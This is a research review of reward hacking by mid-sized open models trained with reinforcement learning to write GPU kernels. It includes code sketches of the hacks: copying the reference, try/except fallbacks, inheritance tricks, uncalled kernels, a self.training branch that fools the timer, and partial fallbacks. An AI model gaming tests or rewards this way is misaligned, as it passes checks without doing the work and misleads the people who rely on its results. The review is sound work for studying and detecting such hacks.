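# What GPU-kernel training shows about reward hacking in mid-sized open models

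## The task, the reward and the projects

In reinforcement learning, a model produces output, a scoring procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Reward hacking means producing output that earns reward without doing the task. Since 2025, several research groups have run into it while using reinforcement learning to teach language models to write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), and they have published how the models did it.

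The models are mid-sized, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and were developed from base models whose weights anyone can download. This makes them attractive as evidence, because frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually have closed weights, and outsiders see little of their training. GPU code also makes hacks easier to study, because the reward is a short formula and a reader can inspect the page or two of code that contains the hack.

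Four projects supply most of the evidence. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the company Cognition AI, describes training a model of 32 billion parameters (32B) after early trials on a 7B one. *AutoTriton* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University and partner institutions, describes training an 8B model. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), based at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon Web Services, describes training another 8B model. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and elsewhere, describes training models of 8B and 14B.

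### Kernels, CUDA and Triton

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and computes one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or several operations fused into one. Most people who build neural networks never write kernels and instead use PyTorch, a Python library that has ready-made kernels for common operations and launches them one after another. Those kernels are very efficient for operations that need a lot of computation. But PyTorch loses much of its time between operations, because each one writes its result to the GPU's memory and the next one reads it back, which a fused kernel avoids.

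CUDA is NVIDIA's language for writing kernels. It is close to C++, and the programmer manages threads and memory directly. Triton is a newer, higher-level language similar to Python, and its compiler handles much of that work. Language models are trained on little code in either language. Baronio and colleagues put CUDA at less than 0.01% of the Stack, a large public collection of source code, and Woo and colleagues note that Triton has even fewer good examples.

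Baronio and colleagues' training prompt contains a worked example, a CUDA kernel that adds two arrays. The example has three layers. In the kernel itself, each GPU thread computes its position in the arrays and adds one pair of numbers. A short C++ function wraps the kernel, allocating the output and launching the kernel in blocks of 256 threads. A Python class wraps the C++ function and calls it from its `forward` method. Many of the hacks occur in this outermost layer. It is ordinary PyTorch code, so it can call PyTorch's own addition instead of the new kernel.

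### A KernelBench task

The common benchmark is KernelBench (Ouyang, Guo and Arora, 2025), a set of 250 PyTorch workloads for measuring how well language models write kernels. Level 1 has 100 tasks with a single operation each, such as a convolution, a matrix multiplication or a loss function. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations suited to fusion, such as a convolution followed by a bias and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero). Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures and plays a small part in the training runs discussed here. Only Kevin trained on KernelBench tasks. The other three projects trained on separate collections of PyTorch code and used KernelBench only for evaluation.

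A task gives the model a reference implementation written as a PyTorch module. In one of Kevin's prompts, the reference is a class named `Model` that calls PyTorch's built-in layer normalization, a standard rescaling step in neural networks. The model must return a complete replacement class, `ModelNew`, that computes the same thing with its own CUDA kernels. The instructions rule out PyTorch's neural-network library, `torch.nn`, except for housekeeping such as storing parameters.

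The evaluation then runs both modules on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. Woo and colleagues use five random inputs and require a match on all of them. If the replacement passes, the evaluation times it against the reference. Speedup is the reference's time divided by the replacement's, so 2x means twice as fast as PyTorch. KernelBench reports results as fast_p, the share of kernels that are correct and have a speedup greater than p. At the start of 2025, Ouyang and colleagues found that the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases.

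Both tests in this set-up matter a great deal for reward hacking. The correctness test checks only outputs, and PyTorch defines the right output, so a replacement that calls PyTorch passes no matter how many random inputs are used. The timing test is hard to satisfy honestly. On Level 1, a new kernel often has to beat an operation that specialists have tuned for years, which is why Liu and colleagues warn that Level 2 is not necessarily harder than Level 1 for current models.

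The measured time can also be misleading when the model hasn't hacked the reward. Many of the original tasks use small tensors (arrays of numbers), so the fixed time it takes to launch a kernel makes up much of the running time. Baronio and colleagues enlarged the tensors in the affected tasks before training.

### Reinforcing the better answers in a group

All four projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The method comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. For each task, the training program samples a group of answers from the current model (16 in Kevin's single-turn training), and the evaluation scores each one. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers that score above the group's mean more probable and those below it less probable. The size of the adjustment depends on each answer's group-normalized advantage,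 which is its score minus the group's mean, divided in the original form of GRPO by the group's standard deviation.

In GRPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's worth depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. Some older methods instead train a second network to estimate the expected reward, and compare each answer with that estimate. Under GRPO, a poor answer can be reinforced because the rest of its group is worse. For example, if 15 of 16 kernels fail and the other is a copy of the reference implementation, the model learns to copy. It learns nothing from a group in which all 16 answers score zero.

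Kevin and Dr. Kernel give the model several turns per task, four in Kevin's final training run and three in Dr. Kernel's. After each attempt, the model receives the error message or the measured speedup and tries again. Each attempt earns credit for its own score and for the scores that follow it, so a broken kernel still earns something if it leads to a good one on the next turn. In Kevin, later scores are multiplied by 0.4 for each turn after the attempt.

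### What a copy earns

Kevin's score for a single kernel is

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + t_{\text{PyTorch}} / t_{\text{new}} & \text{if the output is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where the fraction is PyTorch's running time divided by the new kernel's, in other words the speedup.

A genuine CUDA kernel that gives the right output but takes twice as long as PyTorch has a speedup of 0.5x and scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. If the model instead pastes the reference implementation into `ModelNew`, the output is right, the speedup is 1.0x, and the score is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. A genuine kernel with a bug scores 0. Unless something else catches the copy, a genuine kernel outscores it only by running faster than PyTorch, which is the hard part of the task.

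Even good work can score only slightly more than a copy. One solution that Baronio and colleagues highlight is for a task that chains a 3D convolution with three light operations. On its first turn, Kevin wrote a correct, fully fused kernel that ran at 1.06x, for a score of 1.36, which is 0.06 more than a copy. The second attempt did not compile. The third ran at 0.61x and would have scored 0.91. On the seventh turn, the model reached 1.93x, for a score of 2.23. The formula rewards real skill and has no upper limit, but a model has to beat the copy's score before it benefits from that.

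QwQ-32B, the base model for Kevin, was far below that level. Baronio and colleagues evaluated it on 100 tasks with eight turns per trajectory (one run of successive attempts). Only 11% of its trajectories contained a correct kernel, and the mean speedup was 0.08x with failures counted as zero. The best kernel of an average trajectory would have scored about 0.11. The trained Kevin's figures were 46% and 0.40x, for a score of about 0.54. Copying every time would have scored 1.3. The comparison is rough, since these are evaluation tasks and the average hides some very fast kernels, but the gap is large both before and after training.

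Changing the weight on correctness would not have closed the 0.5 gap in reward between a copy and a correct half-speed kernel, because both receive the same correctness bonus. Baronio and colleagues tried weights of 1.0 and 0 in place of 0.3, and the reward stopped rising in both cases. With a weight of 1.0, the model settled for correct kernels and explored speed too little.

The other projects' formulas have the same weakness to different degrees:

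- AutoTriton's reward is 1 for correct Triton code and 0 for everything else. Speed earns nothing, so a copy that gets past the test for Triton code ties with the best kernel anyone could write.
- Dr. Kernel's initial reward is 1 for correctness plus the speedup, capped at 3. A copy would earn 2.0 and a half-speed kernel 1.5.
- TritonRL splits each answer into a plan and the code that carries it out. The plan earns the speedup, capped at 2, and the code earns 1 if it is correct. A copy would earn 1 on each part, against 0.5 and 1 for a half-speed kernel.

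For its final model, every project added checks to the bare formula. These checks are rules, runtime tests or model judges that deny reward to suspected hacks. The figures above show the reward a hack could gain if it got past them.

### How the projects differ

| Project | Base model and size | Language | What earned reward | Length of the RL run | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, Baronio and colleagues | QwQ-32B, after early trials on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | CUDA | Correctness (0.3) plus speedup, uncapped | 180 tasks; 40 steps, 80 gradient steps | Link to the 32B weights on Hugging Face |
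| AutoTriton, Li and colleagues | Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning | Triton | Correctness only | 6,302 samples for one epoch at batch size 64, about 98 steps | Model released; code promised in the paper |
| TritonRL, Woo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Triton | Speedup (capped at 2) for the plan, correctness for the code | 2 epochs at batch size 32 | Code and datasets promised "soon" in February 2026 |
| Dr. Kernel, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 base models, 8B and 14B | Triton | Correctness plus speedup (capped at 3); later also the kernel's share of GPU time | 300 rollout steps | Environment, training code, models and data listed on GitHub |

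The projects also started reinforcement learning from different points. Baronio and colleagues applied it directly to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that had already been through heavy training of a similar kind. The other groups first fine-tuned their models on worked examples from stronger ones. Li and colleagues used 14,102 examples, some of them written by DeepSeek-R1. Woo and colleagues built two sets of about 60,000 each, one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Liu and colleagues collected 8,000 five-turn trajectories from GPT-5. This stage helps because, as *AMDKernelVault* (2026) explains for kernels on AMD's chips, an unprepared model's early attempts often fail to compile, so it has little to learn from during reinforcement learning. But the stage also makes the origin of a hack harder to trace, because a habit in the final model may come from the base model, the worked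 examples or the reinforcement learning.

Step counts are also hard to compare because each project defines a step differently. Each step of Kevin's final run used 8 tasks, with 16 trajectories of 4 turns per task, which produced 512 kernels for two gradient updates. The whole run produced about 20,000 kernels and made fewer than two passes over the 180 tasks. Dr. Kernel's 300 steps would produce roughly 230,000 kernels if its batch size of 16 counts tasks. Woo and colleagues trained the default TritonRL on the single-operation part of a collection of about 11,000 tasks, so at their batch size the run would have taken fewer than 690 steps.

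Kevin's run was short because each full run took several days on the available hardware and longer training tended to end in repetitive nonsense, which the group managed to delay until about step 100. A hack that needs several hundred updates to develop could not have appeared in that run.

Speedups do not transfer well between the projects either. Baronio and colleagues measured theirs on NVIDIA's H200, Liu and colleagues on the H100, and Woo and colleagues on the L40S. Baronio and colleagues caution that their speedups hold only for the H200 and the tensor sizes in the tasks.

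The finished models were strong for their size in the narrow field of GPU kernels. With 16 trajectories of eight turns per task, Kevin solved 82% of the evaluation tasks, against 56% for QwQ-32B and 38% for OpenAI's o4-mini. On Level 2, 25.6% of the kernels from Dr. Kernel's 14B model were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Two frontier models of 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, reached 26.7% and 28.6%. Liu and colleagues counted detected hacks as failures in these figures.

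How much an outsider can verify depends on what each project released. Kevin's announcement, *Kevin-32B* by Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), links to the weights of the final model. Li and colleagues promised a model and code, and they released at least the model, since Liu and colleagues later ran it and counted its hacks. As of the February 2026 version of their paper, Woo and colleagues had promised their code and datasets but not yet released them. Dr. Kernel has the fullest release, which includes KernelGym, the environment that runs, times and checks the kernels. *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark from another team built around production code, includes results for Dr. Kernel on NVIDIA's newer B200. It also reports that other systems built around KernelBench did not reproduce their results in its setting.

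More projects followed in 2026. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes the closest in size, CUDAPERF, which is based on Qwen3-32B. Its training combines a verifiable reward with a reward for the structure of the code. The model solved 84% of its KernelBench tasks when trained with the verifiable reward alone and 76% with the structural reward alone.

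Other projects have tried different reward functions. *DRTriton* (2026) compared several ways of turning speedup into reward on a 1.5B model, well below the size range covered here. With a logarithmic reward, which grows more slowly as speedup increases, 18.6% of the Level 1 results were faster than PyTorch, compared with 3.1% with a reward proportional to speedup. *AMDKernelVault* gives partial credit for code that merely compiles, on the grounds that correct kernels are too rare at first to learn from. Baronio and colleagues had tried this and dropped it because their model began to produce kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

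## Establishing which model found which hack

Models of 7B to 32B found several ways to earn reward for kernels they had not properly written, nearly all of which left the computation to PyTorch. One example from an 8B model also made the code look faster than it was. The four main papers do not report any model in this size range changing a task's tensor sizes, saving an answer for reuse, or moving work to where the timer would not measure it.

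The papers discuss hacks by the model in training, hacks by other models that the researchers tested for comparison, and flaws that the researchers themselves found in the test software, so it is easy to lose track of which model found which hack when reading the papers side by side. Some of these hacks and flaws are not evidence about mid-sized models.

The code sketches below leave out everything that doesn't matter to the hack, name the submitted class `ModelNew`, and shorten `torch.nn` to `nn`.

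### Handing the whole task to PyTorch

The crudest hacks come from the early runs of Baronio and colleagues. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and saw it call the reference implementation in three ways. The model failed to learn the task, and they moved on to QwQ-32B.

One way was simply to copy the reference. The task in the published example is a ReLU:

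```python
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return nn.functional.relu(x)   # PyTorch does everything
```

Baronio and colleagues say they responded by giving zero reward to any code that contains `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`. The actual rule must have been looser, since their prompt lets the model store parameters with `torch.nn`, and the solution they highlight in their appendix does so.

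The 7B model also wrapped broken CUDA code in a try/except statement, which is how Python catches errors:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    try:
        return my_cuda_relu(x)         # broken
    except Exception:
        return nn.functional.relu(x)   # PyTorch takes over
```

The published example prints a message saying that the custom kernel failed and the default ReLU is taking over. A careful programmer might write the same fallback for a product that must not crash, but in this evaluation it raises the score from 0 to about 1.3. Python only reaches the fallback if the CUDA code raises an error, so a kernel that runs but returns wrong numbers would still score 0.

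The third way was inheritance:

```python
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    ...                                # an attempt in CUDA

class ModelNew(Model):                 # Model is the reference
    pass
```

In Python, a class that inherits from another gets all of its methods, and `pass` means the new class adds nothing. The second definition also replaces the first, because they have the same name. The evaluation therefore runs the reference under a new name and never runs the CUDA attempt above it. Baronio and colleagues dealt with both tricks by giving no reward to code that contained `try`, `except` or `pass`.

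They do not label these three examples by model, but the examples match what their main text attributes to "smaller models like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B". That wording could include other small models. The only other one they mention is a 14B model from the same family, which they used in two side experiments. It overfitted to easy tasks in one and stopped writing out its reasoning in the other, and they mention no hacks from it.

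Woo and colleagues cite the Kevin paper, by Baronio and colleagues, for the claim that such hacks are particularly common in models with 8B parameters or fewer. That claim is stronger than the paper's. Baronio and colleagues call the hacks frequent in their small model and mention "instances" in stronger ones, but they give no rates and don't name an 8B model.

Li and colleagues provide separate evidence at 8B. A Triton kernel carries the label `@triton.jit`, which tells the compiler to build the function for the GPU. They searched their models' answers for this label and found that every version they tested produced some answers without it: the finished AutoTriton, one trained without the rule that requires the label, one with supervised fine-tuning only, and the base model before any of their training.

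Such an answer was a reward hack for the model trained on test results alone, which earned full reward for correct PyTorch code. The finished AutoTriton had earned nothing for such code during training, so when it still wrote some, it was failing at the task rather than hacking its reward.

### Kernels that never run

The rule about `@triton.jit` looks at what the code contains and ignores what it does. AutoTriton got past the rule by writing a kernel and then not using it. In the example that Li and colleagues give, the task is a convolution followed by a ReLU and an added bias:

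```python
@triton.jit
def relu_bias_kernel(...):
    ...                                # plausible Triton code

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        x = self.conv(x)
        return torch.relu(x) + self.bias   # nothing calls the kernel
```

The label is there and the output is right, so the code earns full reward, but PyTorch does all three steps.

This is the best-supported attribution. AutoTriton's developers report the hack, and Liu and colleagues found it again when they ran the released model. Woo and colleagues' verifier also rejected many AutoTriton kernels with correct output, although it counts uncalled kernels together with other failures.

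Li and colleagues saw similar hacking when they trained an 8B-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning first. They write that most of the hacked answers followed the uncalled-kernel pattern. But they add that the code often broke Triton's basic syntax and used PyTorch instead, which sounds more like code with no kernel at all.

Liu and colleagues publish a more elaborate example. The task is layer normalization, and the code contains a Triton kernel for it that never runs. The code also checks which mode it is running in:

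```python
class ModelNew(nn.Module):             # layernorm_kernel is defined above
    def forward(self, x):
        if self.training:              # True by default
            return shortcut(x)         # skips the real computation
        return full_computation(x)
```

Every PyTorch module has a `training` flag because some layers have to behave differently during training. The flag is on by default, and the evaluation timed the code with it on, so it timed the shortcut.

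Under Dr. Kernel's initial reward, an inflated speedup could bring up to 4.0, twice what a plain copy earns.

It is less clear how the code passed the correctness test, which it had to do before the environment would time it. The shortcut's output may have been close enough to the right one, or the correctness test may have run in the other mode. Liu and colleagues' description fits both explanations.

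It is also unclear which model wrote the code. The code appears next to the training curves of a run that started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which suggests that one of the paper's own models wrote it. But the paper also cites the same figure when describing AutoTriton's failure to call its kernels, and the code satisfies the `@triton.jit` rule that was part of AutoTriton's training. Both candidates have 8B parameters, so the model's size is fairly certain.

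To catch this, KernelGym records every Triton kernel that the code launches, times the code in both modes, and marks it as incorrect if no kernel ran. This check also flagged some output from their 14B model. That code must have been plain PyTorch, defined a kernel without calling it, or perhaps used a fallback after an error. The paper doesn't break these cases down further or show an example from the 14B model.

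### A real kernel for the cheap part

A launch check can't stop a model from writing a real kernel for a trivial operation and leaving the expensive one to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues saw this on Level 2 tasks after they had moved to a larger model. It fused simple operations such as ReLU and Max and left the convolution untouched:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    x = self.conv(x)                   # expensive, left to PyTorch
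    return relu_max_kernel(x)          # cheap, custom kernel
```

They publish no code for this case, so the sketch follows their description. They attribute the behaviour to "stronger models" without naming them. This probably means QwQ-32B, since the passage comes directly after they explain their switch to that model, but this is an inference.

Unlike in the earlier cases, the kernel runs, and fusing two light operations can make the code slightly faster than PyTorch without any trick. But the kernel does not do the hard part of the task.

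There is plenty of evidence for the same pattern at 8B. Li and colleagues show AutoTriton writing a kernel for the ReLU and bias and calling PyTorch for the convolution, and they describe such low-quality work as highly prevalent across all the models they evaluated. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the only custom kernel sums over channels. They put its share of the total GPU time at 0.014%. (A ratio printed next to that figure, 0.0014, would make it 0.14%, which is still next to nothing.)

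TritonRL's case is milder. Woo and colleagues show one piece of invalid code from the model's own reinforcement learning, for a layer of a graph neural network:

```python
def forward(self, x, adj):
    own = triton_linear(x, w1, b1)     # custom kernel
    mixed = torch.bmm(adj, x)          # left to PyTorch
    return own + triton_linear(mixed, w2, b2)
```

Here the custom kernel performs two full matrix multiplications and leaves only a third, `torch.bmm`, to PyTorch. It does much more than a kernel that only computes a ReLU, but the verifier counts both as invalid. The example is a fusion task, and the default TritonRL was trained only on single operations, so this output probably comes from one of the variant runs that included harder tasks.

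Models with no kernel training also behaved this way. Woo and colleagues tested ordinary Qwen3 models of 8B, 14B and 32B on fusion tasks, and their verifier rejected most of the tasks that each model had apparently solved. They name partial implementations that hand work to PyTorch as a main reason for weak results on these tasks, but do not say how much of each model's rejected code did this.

### Is a partial fallback a hack?

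Baronio and colleagues call this reward hacking, but Liu and colleagues call it "lazy optimization" and treat it as a separate problem.

A third view comes from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, which covers HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. It describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on HIP kernels that another model generated, followed by reinforcement learning. After the fine-tuning, the 14B model left a transposed convolution to PyTorch and fused the bias, clamping, scaling and division that followed it. On another task, it left a 3D convolution alone and fused the four activation functions and the bias after it.

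The group presents this as better judgement about what to optimize, because they had seen more ambitious attempts fail. Before fine-tuning, the model often tried to rewrite a whole computation and produced code that did not compile. One of the weakest attempts after fine-tuning defined four separate kernels for a single task and broke off before finishing the `forward` method.

Liu and colleagues also present an example of good fusion from Dr. Kernel's 8B model that leaves a convolution in PyTorch, with custom kernels accounting for 86.15% of the GPU time. They report that the model tried to write convolutions in Triton during training but could not match cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of highly tuned kernels for neural networks.

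Whether a partial fallback is a hack depends on the instructions. Kevin's prompt rules out `torch.nn` for computation, so a solution that keeps PyTorch's convolution breaks an explicit rule, and calling it a hack seems right.

TritonRL's training prompt is looser. The model is told to replace as many PyTorch operators as possible and aim for maximum speedup, and it is free to choose its approach. The judge that scores the answer applies a stricter rule that the prompt does not state, which is that all core computation must be in Triton. An engineer with the same prompt might well leave a convolution to cuDNN, because a slower replacement would defeat the purpose. A partial fallback in TritonRL is therefore better evidence of a gap between the prompt and the scoring than of a model evading a clear instruction.

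Some code with this structure came from a compiler rather than a language model. Woo and colleagues found an example in KernelBook, the collection of PyTorch and Triton code that supplied their training tasks. In the example, a Triton kernel adds a bias and a ready-made PyTorch kernel performs the convolution. PyTorch's compiler generated the Triton code in KernelBook, and there are good engineering reasons to split the work this way.

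### Examples that have no known author

Woo and colleagues built TritonRL's verifier to catch kernels that merely copy data and kernels that use hardcoded constants, but they do not report either hack from their own model, so neither can be attributed to TritonRL.

The paper's appendix shows three pieces of invalid code and attributes them only to "the baseline models". These baselines range from 8B models to the 685B DeepSeek-R1 and include Claude 3.7, whose size is unknown, so none of the examples is evidence about models of a particular size.

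One of the three has no kernel. It calls PyTorch's average pooling instead, and the code contains a comment that a custom kernel would be needed and is missing.

Another is a 3D convolution with a Triton kernel that adds the bias:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    out = self.conv3d(x)               # PyTorch's convolution
    if self.conv3d.bias is not None:   # off by default
        out = triton_add_bias(out, self.conv3d.bias)
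    return out
```

Woo and colleagues class this as a real kernel for a minor step, but the bias is off by default, so the kernel never runs. If someone turns the bias on, PyTorch's convolution adds it, and the Triton kernel then adds it again. The output is therefore right only when the kernel has no effect. In practice this is an uncalled kernel, and a launch check like KernelGym's would catch it at the default setting.

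The remaining example should perform group normalization, which rescales groups of numbers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

```python
@triton.jit
def groupnorm_kernel(...):
    x = tl.load(x_ptr + offsets)
    tl.store(out_ptr + offsets, x)     # writes the input back unchanged
```

The original also squares each number and throws the result away, and a comment marks where the real logic should go. If the test inputs are random draws from a standard normal distribution, they already have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, so an unchanged copy of them is close to the right answer and would pass a test with a loose enough tolerance. Woo and colleagues do not report whether it passed.

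This example is headed "hardcoded output", although its code hardcodes nothing. The description of the verifier and the judge's instructions also mention constants as something to look for, but no example contains one. A fixed answer would be hard to get past the correctness test because it would have to match the reference on five random inputs, which is possible only if the correct output hardly depends on the input.

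### Flaws in the test software

Baronio and colleagues also describe a bug in KernelBench's evaluation that is easy to mistake for a hack Kevin learned. The evaluation ran the reference implementation first, then immediately ran the new kernel, giving it the reference's output tensor to write into. That tensor still held the right answers, so a kernel that computed only half of the output correctly and left the other half untouched would pass the comparison.

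How a submission asks for memory probably affects whether the old answers survive. The worked example in Kevin's prompt creates its output with a function that fills it with zeros, which would erase them:

```cpp
auto out = torch::zeros_like(a);       // clears the memory
auto out = torch::empty({...});        // leaves old contents in place
```

The convolution kernel that Baronio and colleagues highlight as good work uses the second form. This is normal practice, because a complete kernel overwrites all of the memory, so clearing it first wastes time. A model could therefore benefit from the bug without intending to cheat, if its kernel left part of the output unwritten by mistake and passed by luck.

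The bug could have shaped training. A kernel that did half the computation would have run faster and scored higher than a complete one, so reinforcement learning would have favoured it. But there is no report that this happened. Baronio and colleagues call the bug a "hack" and say their fixes to the benchmark were crucial against reward hacking. Their account of what the models did covers copying, try/except, inheritance and partial fallbacks, but not incomplete outputs. They fixed the bug by running the new kernel before the reference.

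Other precautions can give a similar false impression:

- **Larger tensors.** It was the researchers, not Kevin, who enlarged the tensors in some of its tasks.
- **Caps on speedup.** Liu and colleagues chose theirs so that rare timing errors can't produce huge scores, and Woo and colleagues chose theirs to keep training stable.
- **Clipped rewards.** The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab tracks the last 100 rewards and clips any that lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Its stated reason is abnormal timing measurements on the GPU.

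All of these guard against noise as much as against cheating, and none of them is a report that a model manipulated the timer.

### Timing hacks and altered tasks

A timing hack makes the measured time shorter than the real time of the computation. For example, code could send its work to a separate GPU queue that the timer does not wait for, or save the answer from an early run and return it on later ones. A problem-altering hack changes the task, for instance by cutting the number of inputs in a batch so there is less to compute.

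The branch on `self.training` is the only documented case from a mid-sized model that comes close to a timing hack. It inflated the measured speedup, and it worked because the evaluation timed the code in only one mode. Whether it fully meets the definition depends on which computation the correctness test ran, which is still an open question. If the test ran the full computation while the timer ran the shortcut, it was a timing hack. If both ran the shortcut, the code was a faster way to get an acceptable answer, and the timer measured its speed correctly.

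For altered tasks there is not even a borderline case. The closest is the average-pooling example from Woo and colleagues, which was written by an unknown model. That submission includes its own function for generating inputs, which creates two small 1-by-128 arrays. Using this function in the evaluation would have made the problem smaller, but the code would have crashed because the function supplies two inputs and the submitted class accepts only one. The function is more likely to be boilerplate that the model carried over from an example.

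CUDA-L1, another 2025 project, could be mistaken for evidence about mid-sized models. According to Woo and colleagues, it applied contrastive reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671B parameters. DeepSeek-V3's weights are open, so a general statement about "open models trained to write kernels" would include it. Woo and colleagues also group CUDA-L1 with Kevin, as large models of 32B to 671B. But DeepSeek-V3 is about 21 times the size of Kevin, so any timing, caching or size-changing hack from CUDA-L1 doesn't show that a model of 32B or less would find the same one.

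The lack of reports at 7B to 32B is weaker evidence than a negative result would be. Kevin's published rules look for particular words in the code, and KernelGym's check tests whether any Triton kernel ran. Code that launched a kernel once, saved the result and returned it afterward could pass both. The researchers might have noticed an impossible speedup by eye, but they do not describe a systematic search for cached answers.

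### Hacks by model size

In the table, "not reported" means that no example or description links the hack to a model of that size. The 14B entries for Dr. Kernel are based only on the launch check, which shows that no Triton kernel ran but not why.

| Hack | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch code with no kernel | Kevin's early runs | AutoTriton and its base model | Dr. Kernel, exact form not stated | Not reported |
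| Try/except with PyTorch as the fallback | Kevin's early runs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Inheriting from the reference class | Kevin's early runs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Uncalled kernel | Only as part of the inheritance hack | AutoTriton; Dr. Kernel's published example | Dr. Kernel, exact form not stated | Not reported |
| Branch on `self.training` that skips work | Not reported | Dr. Kernel's published example, possibly written by AutoTriton | Not reported | Not reported |
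| Partial fallback | Not reported | AutoTriton, TritonRL, Dr. Kernel | Stanford's HIP model, which its developers do not call a hack | Kevin |
| Kernel that only copies its input (one example, model unnamed) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hardcoded constants | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Exploiting the recycled output tensor | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
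| Saved answers, or work hidden from the timer | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Changed tensor sizes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

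## Counting the hacks and comparing the counts

AutoTriton is a useful example for learning to read the published hacking rates, because two other teams tested it after its release and got very different numbers. Woo and colleagues ran it on KernelBench with and without their check for genuine Triton code. The check lowered the share of tasks solved from 87% to 57% on Level 1 and from 94% to 1% on Level 2. Liu and colleagues ran the same model on Level 1 and found hacking in about 10% of cases.

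Someone who saw only one of these results could conclude that AutoTriton cheats about a tenth of the time, a third of the time or nearly always. The results differ because the two teams counted different things and their checks reject different code.

### One answer or ten

Woo and colleagues report pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten sampled answers succeeds. When the check is on, the same answer must both produce the right output and pass the check.

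Liu and colleagues sample eight answers per task and allow up to three turns for each. They report a "hacking ratio" but do not say whether it is a share of all answers or only of those with the right output.

A low rate per answer can affect most tasks once there are ten answers to each. If a model hacks in 10% of its answers and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one hack in ten is

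$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

so hacks would turn up on 65% of tasks.

Answers to the same task are not fully independent, because a model that hacks a task once is likely to hack it again. With 100 tasks and ten answers each, a 10% hack rate means 100 hacks, which could be all ten answers on 10 tasks or one answer on every task.

Passing answers also clustered heavily on the same tasks for KernelLLM, the other kernel-trained model that Woo and colleagues audited. This 8B model was trained on KernelBook's pairs of PyTorch and Triton code, without reinforcement learning. On Level 1, 32% of its single answers passed the check. If its answers were independent, about 98% of tasks would have had at least one passing answer among ten, but only 42% did.

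Sampling ten answers per task can also hide invalid code. AutoTriton's validity score of 97% on Level 1 means that 97% of tasks had at least one answer that passed the check, not that 97% of all answers passed. When Woo and colleagues counted one answer per task, 65% passed.

These are the Level 1 figures for AutoTriton and what each one counts:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 10% | Cases that Liu and colleagues' check flagged as hacking |
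| 35% | Single answers that failed Woo and colleagues' check, whether or not the output was right |
| 3% | Tasks on which all ten answers failed that check |
| 30 points | Tasks on which some answers had the right output, but none of those answers passed the check |

### What the 30-point drop means

If Woo and colleagues computed both scores from the same answers, the drop from 87% to 57% represents 30 tasks. On each, AutoTriton produced the right output at least once, but only with code that the check rejected.

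The drop does not show how many answers were hacks. One rejected answer with the right output is enough to put a task among the 30, so the drop could come from as few as 30 answers in 1,000, or 3%. It also leaves out any hacks on the other 57 tasks, which each needed only one good answer to count as solved.

The single-answer figure gives a rough upper limit. About 35% of answers failed the check, but some of those must also have had the wrong output and would have earned no reward anyway. The share of answers with the right output but rejected code is therefore between 3% and about 35%, a range that includes Liu and colleagues' 10%.

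A 10% hack rate could produce a drop of this size. On 43 of the Level 1 tasks, none of AutoTriton's ten answers was both right and valid. Suppose the model could not solve these tasks honestly, and each answer had a 10% chance of passing the tests with a hack. Hacks would then appear on 65% of the 43 tasks, or 28 of them, which is close to the actual 30. The match is partly luck, since the two teams used different checks and real answers are not independent, but it does show that the two audits don't contradict each other on Level 1.

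The size of the drop also depends on how often a model passes the tests in the first place. This makes it a poor way to compare models:

| Model | Level | Solved without the check | Solved with the check | Share of apparent successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelLLM | 1 | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| AutoTriton | 1 | 87% | 57% | 34% |
| TritonRL, default version | 1 | 81% | 78% | 4% |
| KernelLLM | 2 | 4% | 0% | 100% |
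| AutoTriton | 2 | 94% | 1% | 99% |
| TritonRL, default version | 2 | 77% | 23% | 70% |

KernelLLM lost 14 points on Level 1, less than half of AutoTriton's loss, although its single answers failed the check about twice as often. It had fewer points to lose because it failed the tests on most tasks. KernelLLM was never trained on a reward, so its invalid code isn't reward hacking in the strict sense.

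TritonRL dropped by at most 3 points on Level 1, which Woo and colleagues cite as a sign that it learned to write genuine code. On Level 2, the default version dropped by 54 points, and they acknowledge among their limitations that shortcuts are harder to suppress there.

Each team's own model also has an advantage under that team's check, because the model was trained against it. Liu and colleagues' check flagged 1.7% of cases from Dr. Kernel's 14B model on Level 1, compared with 10% of AutoTriton's. The low figure shows that training against the check worked, but it is little evidence of how often the model uses hacks that the check can't detect.

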